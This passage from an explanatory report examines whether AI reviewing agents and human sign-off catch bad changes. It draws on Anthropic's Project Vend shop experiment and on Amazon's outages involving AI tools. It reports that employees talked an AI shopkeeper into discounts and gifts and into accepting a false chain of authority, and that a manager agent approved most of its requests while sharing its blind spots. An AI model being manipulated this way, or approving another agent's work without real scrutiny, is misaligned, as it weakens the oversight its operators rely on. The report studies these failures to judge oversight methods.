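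How relevant, clear and concise the comments were had no meaningful connection with whether a pull request was accepted or how quickly it was resolved. This resembles the pipeline that Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested, where correct objections often changed nothing. But a relevant, clear and concise comment can still make a false claim about a bug, so we can't tell from this study whether correct comments changed the outcome.

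### A manager agent in a shop

Reviewing agents can also approve business decisions, where there may be no test suite. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of Claude called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into discounts and gifts. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

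The manager denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. An approval rate of almost 90% would be fine if almost 90% of the requests were sensible. Anthropic doesn't report how many were, but the other results suggest that many were not. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the entire price of a sale.

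The shops did start to make a profit, but Anthropic thinks this may have been in spite of the manager. It had also given Claudius newer models, better tools and instructions to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and it considers the required research one of the most effective changes. The comparison has no control group and all the figures are self-reported, but Anthropic is unusually frank about how little the reviewer helped.

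Anthropic says that the manager had many of the same deficiencies and blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent saw a problem. The manager praised the idea and drafted terms. It cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures contracts.

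The agents were also confused about who had authority. Employees persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a vote had made one of them the head of the business, and Anthropic's staff had to intervene. A proposer should not decide who its reviewer is. Anthropic did keep one control from both agents by giving Claudius no access to a payment system, so Claudius had to go to a person before buying anything.

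### Did Amazon bring back human sign-off?

Press reports in early 2026 said Amazon had responded to outages by requiring more human approval of AI-assisted work. Amazon disputes much of this, and the reports concern two separate problems.

The earlier one was an outage in December 2025 at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to GeekWire, the *Financial Times* cited four people who described a 13-hour interruption involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon replied that the interruption affected one service in one region, and that a user had caused it by setting access permissions incorrectly, which could have happened with any tool. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is the clearest evidence that Amazon added a human check, because the company itself confirms it.

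Amazon's shopping site failed several times in March 2026, and one failure stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a *Financial Times* report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told her that no such rule existed, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

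*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of an internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. In other internal documents, Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes this as a temporary policy covering about 335 critical systems. Amazon probably did make some changes harder to release, but the rule about senior engineers remains disputed.

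We can't tell from either case how well a reviewing agent works, since there is no report that one approved the faulty changes. Amazon attributes the AI-related incident on the shopping site to an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A second model reading the same page might well have agreed with the advice, as reviewers often did in the experiment by Zheng, Li and colleagues when the shared record was outdated. A senior engineer would be a better check only if they knew the page was wrong or looked for other evidence.

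Human sign-off also brings back the shortage of reviewers that led companies to use agents. Limiting extra checks to a few hundred critical systems, as Amazon reportedly did, makes the shortage more manageable. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month both before and after the surge in changes, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Requiring a human signature on every change could produce many more of those approvals without getting people to examine more code.
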